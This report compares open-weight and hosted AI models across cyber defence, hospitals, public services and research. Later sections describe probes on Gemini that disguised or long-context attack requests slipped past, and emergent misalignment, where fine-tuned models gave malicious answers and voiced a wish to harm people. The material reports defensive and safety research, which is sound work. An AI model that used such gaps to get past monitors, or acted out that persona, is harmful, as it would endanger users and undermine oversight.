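Foreign institutions have had a harder time getting access. Glasswing's expansion in June reached more than 15 countries, but until October only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). OpenAI's $1 billion started with the United States, with partner countries to follow. In November OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described work with NATO, which had used up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a month. Patients' records are just as easy to steal from a hospital in a country without close ties to the United States, but that hospital has less reason to expect such help.

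Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon. This is only one case, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a decision within hours. An individual applying to OpenAI during an attack might also have to find a physical security key first. A victim who has neither gained approval nor downloaded an open model will be in trouble, so it is sensible to apply in advance, much as Hugging Face advised downloading a model in advance.

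### What approval cannot provide

Confidentiality is harder to solve. Anthropic required members of its verification programme to let it retain their data, and told customers whose contracts ruled this out to set up a separate workspace. The October version of the programme keeps the requirement, with exceptions for certain customers and models. OpenAI decides on zero data retention separately from Daybreak access. *Cybersecurité et IA* (2026), from the French technology site LeMagIT, describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

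Providers have a good reason to insist on seeing what vetted users do with their models, because it is hard to spot an attacker posing as a defender otherwise. But some defenders aren't allowed to show their work to anyone, so better vetting can't fully solve the problem.

Members also depend on decisions they don't control. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Once an organisation is admitted, the provider still decides which models its tier can use. OpenAI's Blue members still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model, and must use an older one if they want fewer refusals. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so any team that has built tools around it must switch by then. Governments can also intervene, as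 the United States did in June when its order led Anthropic to cut off two models.

After the July incident, Kelley advised keeping a vetted model on one's own machines as a backup in case the hosted one refuses. The backup has to be an open-weight model or one that the organisation has trained itself. Defenders also need such a model when they must analyse evidence that cannot leave the building, or when they work on a network with no internet connection.

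## What do organisations learn by running models themselves?

Hospitals and law firms, like security teams, handle material that must stay in the building. A downloaded model lets them work on it there, even without an internet connection. They can also train the model further in a language or trade that its developer neglected. The model does not change until they replace it, which *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of small models that extract facts from radiology reports, counts as an advantage. For example, a hospital that tracks diagnoses over many years needs to know that a change in the numbers comes from the patients and not from a new version of the model.

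An organisation that runs a model itself can also examine failures more easily, because it can run the same input through the same weights again and change one thing at a time. An API customer can log its own requests, but it cannot see any filters or instructions that the provider adds, and the version that made the mistake may no longer be available.

Organisations can sometimes run a model locally even if its weights aren't public. Google sells a version of its closed Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre. The customer's records stay in-house, but the customer still depends on Google's terms.

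### Two hospitals

In July 2025, 22 radiologists at University Hospital Bonn spent a week using DeepSeek-R1 on a server in the hospital's data centre (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026, *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*). They had ten ready-made prompts for jobs such as correcting a report's language or rewriting it for the patient. They used the prompts when they thought it worthwhile, rated the results out of 10 and reported any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if left uncorrected.

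The model did best when it had a text to work from. Language correction got a median quality rating of 8.5, and none of the 13 doctors who reported on it saw a critical error. Drafting a report's conclusion from the findings got a median rating of 6, and three of 16 doctors saw at least one critical error. Suggesting diagnosis codes looked promising, but checking the model's suggestions took nearly as long as looking up the codes.

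These lessons are useful, but the trial was small, relied on doctors to notice the errors themselves, and did not include a hosted model for comparison. The radiologists could probably have learned much the same from ChatGPT if the hospital had let them paste real reports into it. Open weights gave the hospital a way to allow the use of real reports. The information security officer audited the system, the works council insisted that its use stay voluntary, and staff had to pass a course on AI before they could log in. The system is now a regular service for more than 10,000 employees.

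Those conditions also limit what the hospital can learn. Its data protection officer required it to delete chats within 30 days, so a doctor who notices in October that a report from August was wrong can no longer look up the conversation. Nowak and colleagues warn that even on a local server, downloaded software or the files containing the weights could hide code that sends records out. They blocked the server's connections to the internet and set the system to shut down if a forbidden connection became possible.

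Bonn might have achieved the same result without the server by negotiating a suitable contract with a hosted service. European data protection law allows a hospital to have an outside company process its data on agreed terms. Nowak and colleagues say that hospitals in many countries nevertheless forbid outside AI services for clinical data, but they do not report whether Bonn's officers would have accepted such a contract.

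Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has a stronger case for using open weights. Its rule is to process patients' data inside a closed network, so it couldn't use a cloud service for that data under any contract unless it changed the rule. Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) report in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has run on this network since 14 September 2026.

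The team asked the model 180 questions about the hospital's manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines. It answered 10.7% correctly from memory and 81.3% when a single search supplied ten passages. When it could search, read and run code itself, it answered 97.2% correctly. Most of this gain came from questions that required counting or filtering, such as finding every classification with a stay above a certain length.

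The team could also see why the simple search had failed on those questions. The search had often missed a document that the answer depended on. Even when the model received every necessary document, it answered correctly in only 12 of 32 attempts. Running a model locally makes this kind of examination easy, although a team with a hosted model and good logs could have done it too.

Enda and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and demonstrated the system's practical tasks on invented patient data. They have not yet measured whether the system saves doctors time. Staff still have to export data from the health record by hand before the model can use it. So far the hospital has a working tool and has learned a good deal about searching its own documents, but little about how the tool affects care.

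### A government portal and a school language

Portugal's public services portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025. A large technology company supplies the chatbot, which answers questions about more than 2,300 services, from passports to pensions. Researchers at the University of Lisbon worked with the agency responsible for the portal to build a local alternative. It used Gervásio 70B, a Llama model further trained in Portuguese, and searched the same web pages.

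*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between a local system, which combined the model Gervásio with document search, and a hosted one. The local system scored 4.14 out of 5 on direct questions and the hosted one 4.02. On wordier versions of the questions, they scored 3.97 and 4.01. Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers, and its scores may be biased towards the local system because the team made Gervásio from that same model. Without document search, Gervásio scored 3.53 on direct questions and ordinary Llama scored 3.29. Search therefore helped more than the extra training did, and a hosted model can use search just as well.

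The experiment also shows that a system is easier to diagnose for the people who built it. The researchers' local chatbot failed completely on 6% of legitimate questions, and they traced this to a step that wrongly classified those questions as off-topic. With the government's chatbot, they had to type in their questions by hand and could see only the answers, though the agency that pays for it can presumably find out more.

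A hosted service could do this job, since Portugal already uses one and the web pages are public. Branco and colleagues care more about sovereignty, meaning that no foreign company or government should be able to interrupt a public service. Their system is an experiment and has not replaced the official chatbot.

Other public bodies are comparing models before choosing one. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, focuses on open-weight models that authorities can run in their own data centres, including those in KIPITZ, an application the federal administration already uses. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) compares more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam and other Dutch public organisations. Officials learn from such tests what a model can do in their own language, but the tests also work on hosted models.

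A project in Tajikistan used open weights because of the language. Tajik is closely related to Persian, uses the Cyrillic alphabet and has little text online. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) trained Google's open-weight Gemma 3 on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, including the country's school textbooks. They then added 40,000 examples of teacher-style answers. The larger of their two models averaged 63.8% on six Tajik tests, compared with 55.8% for the Gemma model it came from.

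Soro went first to 30 schools, with 770 teachers and over 2,000 students, and then to 100. Teachers reported that it saved them time preparing lessons but was too slow for some live lessons. It also sometimes got local geography wrong. A full study of its effects is still to come.

It isn't clear that Tajik schools needed an open model to get an assistant in their language. A hosted model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the 40,000 examples, and native speakers who checked several hundred of them found few defects, so Gemini could evidently write decent Tajik already. Liashkov and colleagues did not compare Soro's test scores with those of any hosted model. Their better argument is that a compressed version of the smaller model could run on an ordinary gaming graphics card in mountain schools with unreliable internet. This is still a plan, and the schools in the pilot reach Soro over a network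 from a server inside Tajikistan.

The French telecoms company Orange has done similar work for Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from the previous example, and reports that Orange's models with 8 and 14 billion parameters are competitive with much larger commercial systems. Orange is trying the models in internal customer-care pilots. It objects to hosted models because of concerns about cost and local control. A contract could ease these concerns but probably not remove them.

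### DeepSeek R1 as a download and as an app

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and also offered the model through its own free app and website. Most people who tried it probably used the app. The excitement was largely about a little-known Chinese company that seemed to rival American laboratories at a much lower price. In late January, the chip company Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

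Someone who types a patient's history into DeepSeek's app sends it to DeepSeek's servers in China. A company that rents R1 from an American host sends its text to that host, under their contract. In Bonn the text goes to a machine in the same building. All three may use the same weights, so a hospital can't tell whether the model is safe to use from a warning about the app, such as the one the Italian regulator issued in January 2025.

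Some people were also confused about what they had downloaded. DeepSeek released several much smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1, and only these fitted on a laptop. An office that was disappointed by one of them had learned little about the full model.

### The machine and the people to run it

A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. At one byte each, R1's 671 billion parameters would fill 671 gigabytes (GB), but the eight graphics chips in the Bonn hospital's server hold 640 GB in total. The hospital therefore used a compressed version, which stores each parameter less precisely.

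| Model | Parameters | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soro Lite, compressed | 12 billion | 6.6 GB | A gaming graphics card |
| Gervásio 70B, compressed | 70 billion | About 48 GB | One large graphics chip, or ten to serve a crowd |
| DeepSeek-R1, compressed | 671 billion | Under 640 GB | Bonn's server, with eight A100 chips |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,027 billion | 595 GB | Hokkaido's server, with eight H200 chips |
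| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | About 1,400 GB at half a byte per parameter | More than one server like Hokkaido's |

RedMonk considers Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, impractical to run locally. An organisation can therefore be legally free to use the best open weights but still have to rent access to them.

Besides fitting the model into memory, an organisation may have to serve many people at once. When 100 people used Gervásio 70B simultaneously on the Lisbon team's ten chips, most waited up to 30 seconds for 100 tokens. With 500 users, the wait rose to about a minute and a half.

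Owning the server rarely saves money. Research by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, described in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, found that in mid-2025 open models on OpenRouter cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens and closed models $1.86. Hokkaido's server produced 908 tokens a second in its busiest test, or about 78 million a day at that rate. Buying that many tokens at 23 cents per million would cost about $18 a day. The real price would be higher, because the average includes the text customers send in, which is cheaper to process than the text a model writes. But even at ten times the average, a full year would cost about $66,000, while the server itself probably costs well over $200,000.

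That calculation also assumes that the machine is busy day and night. In Bonn's pilot, the busiest hour brought 40 requests, and the server never handled more than two at a time. The savings people expect from open weights come mostly from renting the models on hardware shared by thousands of customers. A hospital that buys its own server is paying for confidentiality and control. The costs are different for small models, such as the one in the radiology study, which ran on a consumer graphics card and matched a leading hosted model at its single task.

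Running a model also takes skilled staff. Bonn needed people who could isolate a network, test that isolation and satisfy five sets of officials. Hokkaido's team built tools for reading scanned forms, searching documents and running code, because the model alone could do none of these things for doctors. University hospitals employ people with these skills, but village clinics usually don't, so the weights alone will not help them much.

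### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Dependence on a provider became a practical problem for Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the government ordered it to block foreign nationals' access. Anthropic cut off every customer because, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) explains, it had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, who included some of its own staff.

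Customers had no notice. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, as did requests from customers' software. New conversations in Anthropic's own apps moved to a model the order didn't affect, such as Opus 4.8. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it began restoring access the next day.

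Most users therefore lost their newest model for 19 days but still had a good one. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, too short for a school or hospital to come to rely on it. The order might have done far more damage a year after the launch.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded a reversal of the Fable 5 ban, according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026). European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could cut off their countries' projects at any time, according to Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026).

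There is less evidence about what customers did. In *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, Palazzolo reports growing interest in open models. Developers and executives who had built apps on closed models such as Fable 5 told her they felt "burned", and she also mentions rising costs as a reason. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week all came from Chinese companies, but the order came on the Friday evening of that week, so it can hardly explain the ranking.

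Later spending data suggest that price mattered at least as much as distrust. Gizmodo reported figures from 70,000 businesses showing that, after Fable 5 returned, it made up 11% of business customers' spending on Anthropic, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. Companies that chose Opus 4.8 still depended on Anthropic. None of these accounts includes a count of the organisations that moved to a model on their own machines.

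An organisation with its own model would have kept working through those 19 days, though probably with a weaker model than Fable 5. An organisation with an account at a second provider would have kept working too, and an account is much cheaper to arrange than a server. Downloaded weights offer better protection against a broader order, such as one cutting a whole country off from every American provider. The allied leaders feared roughly that, and a foreign hospital might reasonably pay to insure against it.

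A provider can also change a service without switching it off. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, overriding earlier agreements to keep nothing. Anthropic said it needed the data to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A hospital that had negotiated zero retention would have had to accept the new terms or do without the new model. That weakens the argument that a good contract is as secure as a local copy.

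A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe had the impression that Fable 5 refused more of their ordinary questions after its return. One person's impression is weak evidence, but customers could not check it because they had no copy of the June version. The user of a downloaded model would still have had the earlier version to compare.

### How many organisations use open models

Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for almost 80% of the tokens used on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and nearly 96% of the revenue. The closed share may have been higher elsewhere, because OpenRouter attracts people who want a choice of models. Nagle told Eastwood that switching is expensive for a company that has built its software around one model. He thinks other objections to open models are based on mistakes, such as the belief that using one makes the user's data public. Nagle is also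 chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models.

In the summer of 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for 63% of businesses' tokens on OpenRouter, up from 4.5% in early 2025, according to a report that RedMonk cites. Nagle and Yue counted all users, not only businesses, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend, but usage clearly shifted a lot.

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running models. It passes every request to a hosted copy, so its figures do not include Bonn's radiologists or Hokkaido's doctors. The growth shows that open models have become popular to rent, but it does not show how many organisations run them on their own machines.

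A November 2026 report by the chairmen of two US House committees covers Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so none of this use would have appeared in sales figures.

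Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs its models on an American service provider's machines. This puts it somewhere between Bonn and an ordinary API customer, because it can adapt the model but another company looks after the hardware.

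The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They concede that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of data going to China. Their worry about where models come from is harder to dismiss, because a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model, then sell it inside another product to a customer who never learns the model's origin.

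Organisations that run open weights still depend on the model's supplier. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so, DoorDash could keep running its existing model for those six months, whereas Fable 5's customers had to find a replacement the same evening they lost access. DoorDash's model would still gradually fall behind newer ones.

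## Which research needs weights, and which can use an API?

Most people will never download a model, but they can still benefit if researchers who do so find better ways to test models or make them safer. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds of use.

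| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | They train a model further for one task or field, usually on a small set of examples. | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | They study the model's weights and what happens inside it as it works. | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | They shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. | 27% | Yes |
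| Modification | They change it in some other way, for instance by editing single layers. | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | They widen its general knowledge with large amounts of new text. | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | They merge models, or join a language model to one that reads images. | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | They measure how well it runs on particular chips or phones. | 1% | Yes |
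| Prompting | They send in text and study the answers. | Not counted | No |

Many papers did several of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Hosted services allowed some fine-tuning and a little examination of models, but not enough for most of the papers that did either. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuning API accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, offered a few standard training methods and did not show any of the model's internals.

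The two totals don't measure how much AI research needs weights. Miller and colleagues discarded papers that only prompted an open model, which left only papers that needed weights in the larger group. They also searched for papers that named a well-known model in the title or abstract, and read the most cited ones first. They left out models released after April 2024, so the study covers little work on models that reason at length or act as agents.

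The closed-model group was narrower still. All 129 papers in its main sample, which covered GPT-4 and Claude 3, used prompting, and none fine-tuned a model. Miller and colleagues therefore searched separately for papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and included eight.

The study is still good evidence that researchers can run more kinds of experiment when they have the weights. For instance, researchers in Singapore found layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical for safety and edited them, which made the models harder to trick into answering dangerous requests. No hosted service lets customers edit a model's layers this way.

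But a new kind of experiment doesn't necessarily help society adapt. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks, a result mainly useful to chemists. Researchers at Stanford used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a cheaper way to adapt a model, in work that has been cited more than 4,000 times. Cheaper adaptation helps fraudsters as well as hospitals with small budgets.

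### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Researchers can prompt both open and closed models, but results from closed models may be less reliable. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that a researcher who uses a closed model often can't draw the conclusion the experiment was meant to support.

Some research needs weights because hosted models change. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%, and GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at mathematics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that the test originally contained only primes, so a model that had switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no would seem to have lost the skill. They could check this because OpenAI still offered both the March and June versions, but nobody outside the company could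 check it today.

OpenAI took the March version of GPT-4 offline in March 2026 and planned to retire the June version and GPT-4 Turbo on 23 October, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. In CSET's sample, 64 papers used GPT-4 models. Other researchers can no longer test most of those papers' findings on the same system, though the findings may well be right.

Newer models don't last much longer. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after launch. That is barely enough time for a researcher to follow a class of pupils through a school year with GPT-5, write up the results, and run the model again to answer a reviewer's questions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models and may sell some developers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. Buying that capacity could let a well-funded study continue, but a doctoral student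 probably couldn't afford it.

Researchers using a hosted product also can't see the provider's hidden instructions and filters. If the product refuses a medical question, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, so a comparison between two companies' products may really be a comparison between their filters.

Researchers also can't see most of a closed model's output probabilities, which rules out some simple tests. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands the physical world. She gives it a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. With the weights, she can check directly whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its most likely word is neither. With a closed model, she has to ask which word makes more sense, and that also tests how well the model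 handles questions. Some APIs provide the probabilities of a few likely words, but not of whichever words she chooses.

A downloaded model solves these problems if the researcher keeps a copy and records the software and hardware used. But it doesn't show what data it was trained on. A high exam score means little if the exam was in that data, and researchers can't be sure from the weights alone whether it was. None of the eight families of open models in CSET's study came with public training data.

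James Landay of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI argues in *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that without the training data, researchers can't study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups of people. They need models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers published the data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. These models are less capable than the best open-weight ones, so researchers often have to choose between a strong model and one whose history they can trace.

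*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* accepts that a closed model is adequate for some research. One dangerous answer from ChatGPT proves that ChatGPT can give it. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that produced it. Researchers studying how chatbots affect teenagers should study the chatbots teenagers use, which are mostly hosted. Much of the research that schools, courts and health services need is also about how people are affected by the products they use.

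### From Llama's internals to a safeguard in Gemini

Weights should matter most for research on a model's internals. One line of this research began with an open-weight model in 2025 and reached a hosted product within about seven months.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheap way to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. A company can have a second language model read every conversation, but that is expensive. The researchers instead tried to get the same information from the model already handling the conversation.

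They used Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. As the model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. McKenzie and colleagues recorded the activations at layer 31 and trained a probe, a very small classifier, to tell from them whether a conversation was high-stakes. The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

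score = (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, **x**₁ is the list of activations for the first token, and **w** is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system flags the conversation. The best probe in the development tests used a weighted average, in which some tokens count for more than others.

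GPT-4o, a hosted model, wrote the training conversations. McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on six other datasets, including doctors' notes and conversations about mental health. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same job. They needed roughly a millionth of the computation, since Llama had to produce the activations anyway.

The probes were not good enough to use alone. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. GPT-4o had also labelled the test conversations, so the probes were partly learning to match its labels, although people checked a sample of them. McKenzie and colleagues suggested using a probe as a first filter and sending the doubtful cases to a larger model.

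Outsiders couldn't have tested this on a leading hosted model, because no provider lets customers read its activations, but Google could test it on its own model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Then they hid attack requests in prompts that also contained whole libraries of code, often more than 900,000 tokens long.

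| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a simple average | 14% | 99% | 48% |
| Probe with a weighted average | 10% | 88% | 43% |
| Google's selected probe | 9% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 9% | 6% | 21% |

The simple average failed because a harmful request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 9,000 to the score. The probe Google selected instead scores ten tokens at a time and uses the highest score. McKenzie and colleagues had introduced a version of this method for Llama, where it did worse than the averages. So the open-weight research supplied a useful idea, but its ranking of the methods did not hold for Gemini's much longer prompts.

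Attacks that another model had disguised as stories still got past the selected probe 42% of the time (last column of the table). Google's best arrangement used the probe first and sent the 8% of prompts with the least certain results to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors overall than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in the public version of Gemini. Research on open weights thus contributed to a change in a widely used product. But simple probes date from 2016, and Google also drew on several other recent papers. It might have made the change without Llama, perhaps a little later.

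A hosted product benefited, and Bernardi and colleagues would class a probe as a control on the model rather than as adaptation. Anyone who runs Llama on their own machine can leave the probe out.

### Emergent misalignment

A better-known safety finding was made first in a hosted model and then in open ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and its output expressed a wish to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

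In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They split the model's activations into 2.1 million recurring patterns and compared them before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", had become much more active. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to the bad behavior, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on GPT-4o.

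Outsiders could test how general the problem was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o, then tried the same training on 12 open models. They ran each experiment twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

The researchers also saved copies of the open models every few steps during training. The models usually learned to write the flawed code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They had no such copies of GPT-4o, so they trained it more gently, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment. An API was enough to discover the problem, and the researchers used open weights to learn how common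 it was and when it began.

Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports OpenAI's account. Blocking a small set of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), published the same month, found that the effect was brittle, with little evidence of a stable internal signature.

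*An Emergent Mirage* also casts doubt on the fix reported by Wang and colleagues, who found that about 200 harmless examples restored a misaligned model. In its experiments, a similarly quick recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

Researchers can continue this debate using DeepSeek-V3.1 for as long as someone keeps its weights. But OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, where the effect was first seen, from its API on 14 January 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions.

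### Standards and regulators

Standards and regulators' tests that have changed because of such work are harder to find. The EU's AI Act does not require developers to look for a toxic persona or install a probe, and no rule required Google to add its probes.

Regulators have sensible reasons to wait before requiring checks of a model's internals. Wang and colleagues propose such checks as an early warning of misbehaviour, and in their tests the toxic persona separated misaligned versions of GPT-4o from normal ones. But a regulator that had required this check in 2025 would now have to decide what *An Emergent Mirage* means for its rule. It would also need access to the internals of every hosted model it wanted to check. Open-weight models are easier to inspect, but a good result applies only to the version tested, because any user can train the model further.

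Organisations that fine-tune models, such as hospitals or security companies, could act without waiting for a regulator. They could save copies during training, test each one for bad behaviour unrelated to the training task, and use the last one that passes. This costs little and would fit into work like Cisco's on its Antares models. It is one of the few results here that could help society adapt fairly directly, though for now it is only a recommendation.

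### Research through a provider

Much of this research could be done without public weights if providers gave outsiders enough access. Most existing programmes give researchers more use of the ordinary product. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a Claude plan to verified heads of laboratories at universities and nonprofits, and up to $50,000 in credits per project to any researcher who applies successfully. Anthropic chooses the recipients at its sole discretion.

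Anthropic has also had a separate route for AI safety researchers. *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* asked them to email a short research plan and links to earlier work, and promised a reply within a few business days. But even $50,000 in credits would not let a researcher see the model's activations, because credits only pay for prompts.

Anthropic's own models are closed, but it relies partly on open ones to train new safety researchers. Fellows in its training program receive four months of funding and mentoring, and Anthropic says they mainly use outside resources such as open-source models and public APIs. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper.

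Fine-tuning through an API has produced important results, including the discovery of emergent misalignment and evidence that harmless training data can weaken safeguards. But OpenAI is ending this access for most outsiders. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to create new jobs either. Other providers may continue to offer fine-tuning, but laboratories that planned research around OpenAI's service will have to change their plans. Miller and colleagues had already warned about depending on a provider in this way, after OpenAI halved the amount of data it accepted while they were writing their report.

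The strongest argument for working with hosted models is that most of the best models are hosted, and some problems may appear only in large models. Most of the open models in CSET's study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, because universities can afford to run models of that size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters. A laboratory that tested only models up to the size of Llama 70B could have concluded that the problem was rare or inconsistent, while customers were fine-tuning larger models that had it.

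Shared facilities can help universities that cannot run the larger open-weight models themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States runs widely used open models on its own computers and lets researchers read and alter the models' activations over the internet, free of charge. A similar service exists in Europe. Researchers who use these services do not need a server or a copy of the weights, but the services depend on someone having published the weights.

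These facilities also show that researchers can look inside a hosted model. OpenAI or Google could give vetted researchers the same access to a closed model, and keep old versions running for them, without releasing the weights. The original GPT-3 API gave outsiders much fuller information about probabilities than the APIs for today's closed models do. Miller and colleagues think that providers limit access largely for commercial reasons, since detailed access might help a competitor work out how the model was made.

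## What does unfiltered model behaviour teach, and who sees it?

Most institutions will learn about AI by using products, and will never study a model's activations. A bank's fraud team that wants to know whether AI can write a convincing scam will open a chatbot and ask for one. If the chatbot refuses, the team learns something about that product, but very little about what the underlying model can do or what a fraudster could get from a different one.

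### What stands between the user and the model

A hosted product has several layers around its model, and each can mislead somebody who is trying to find out what AI can do.

| Layer | What an institution may wrongly conclude | Does it remain in a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, which the provider adds to every conversation | The model can't discuss a subject, when the provider has only forbidden it | No, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
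| Trained refusals | The model lacks knowledge that it only declines to give | Yes, unless somebody removes them |
| Filters, which screen requests and answers | The model can't do a task, when separate software has blocked it | No, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
| Concealed reasoning | A correct answer came from sound reasoning | No, the user can read whatever reasoning the model writes |
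| Unannounced updates | Last term's test still describes the product | No, the files stay the same until the user replaces them |

A product can also make its model look better than it is. If a clinic's staff try ChatGPT, which can search the web, and then download a model without a search tool, that model may answer far fewer questions correctly than they expected.

Hidden reasoning is mainly a problem for professional testers. Providers of hosted models often show only a summary of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) limited its main analyses to models whose reasoning outsiders can read, and covered closed models with hidden reasoning only in additional experiments. Users of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read the models' full reasoning, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

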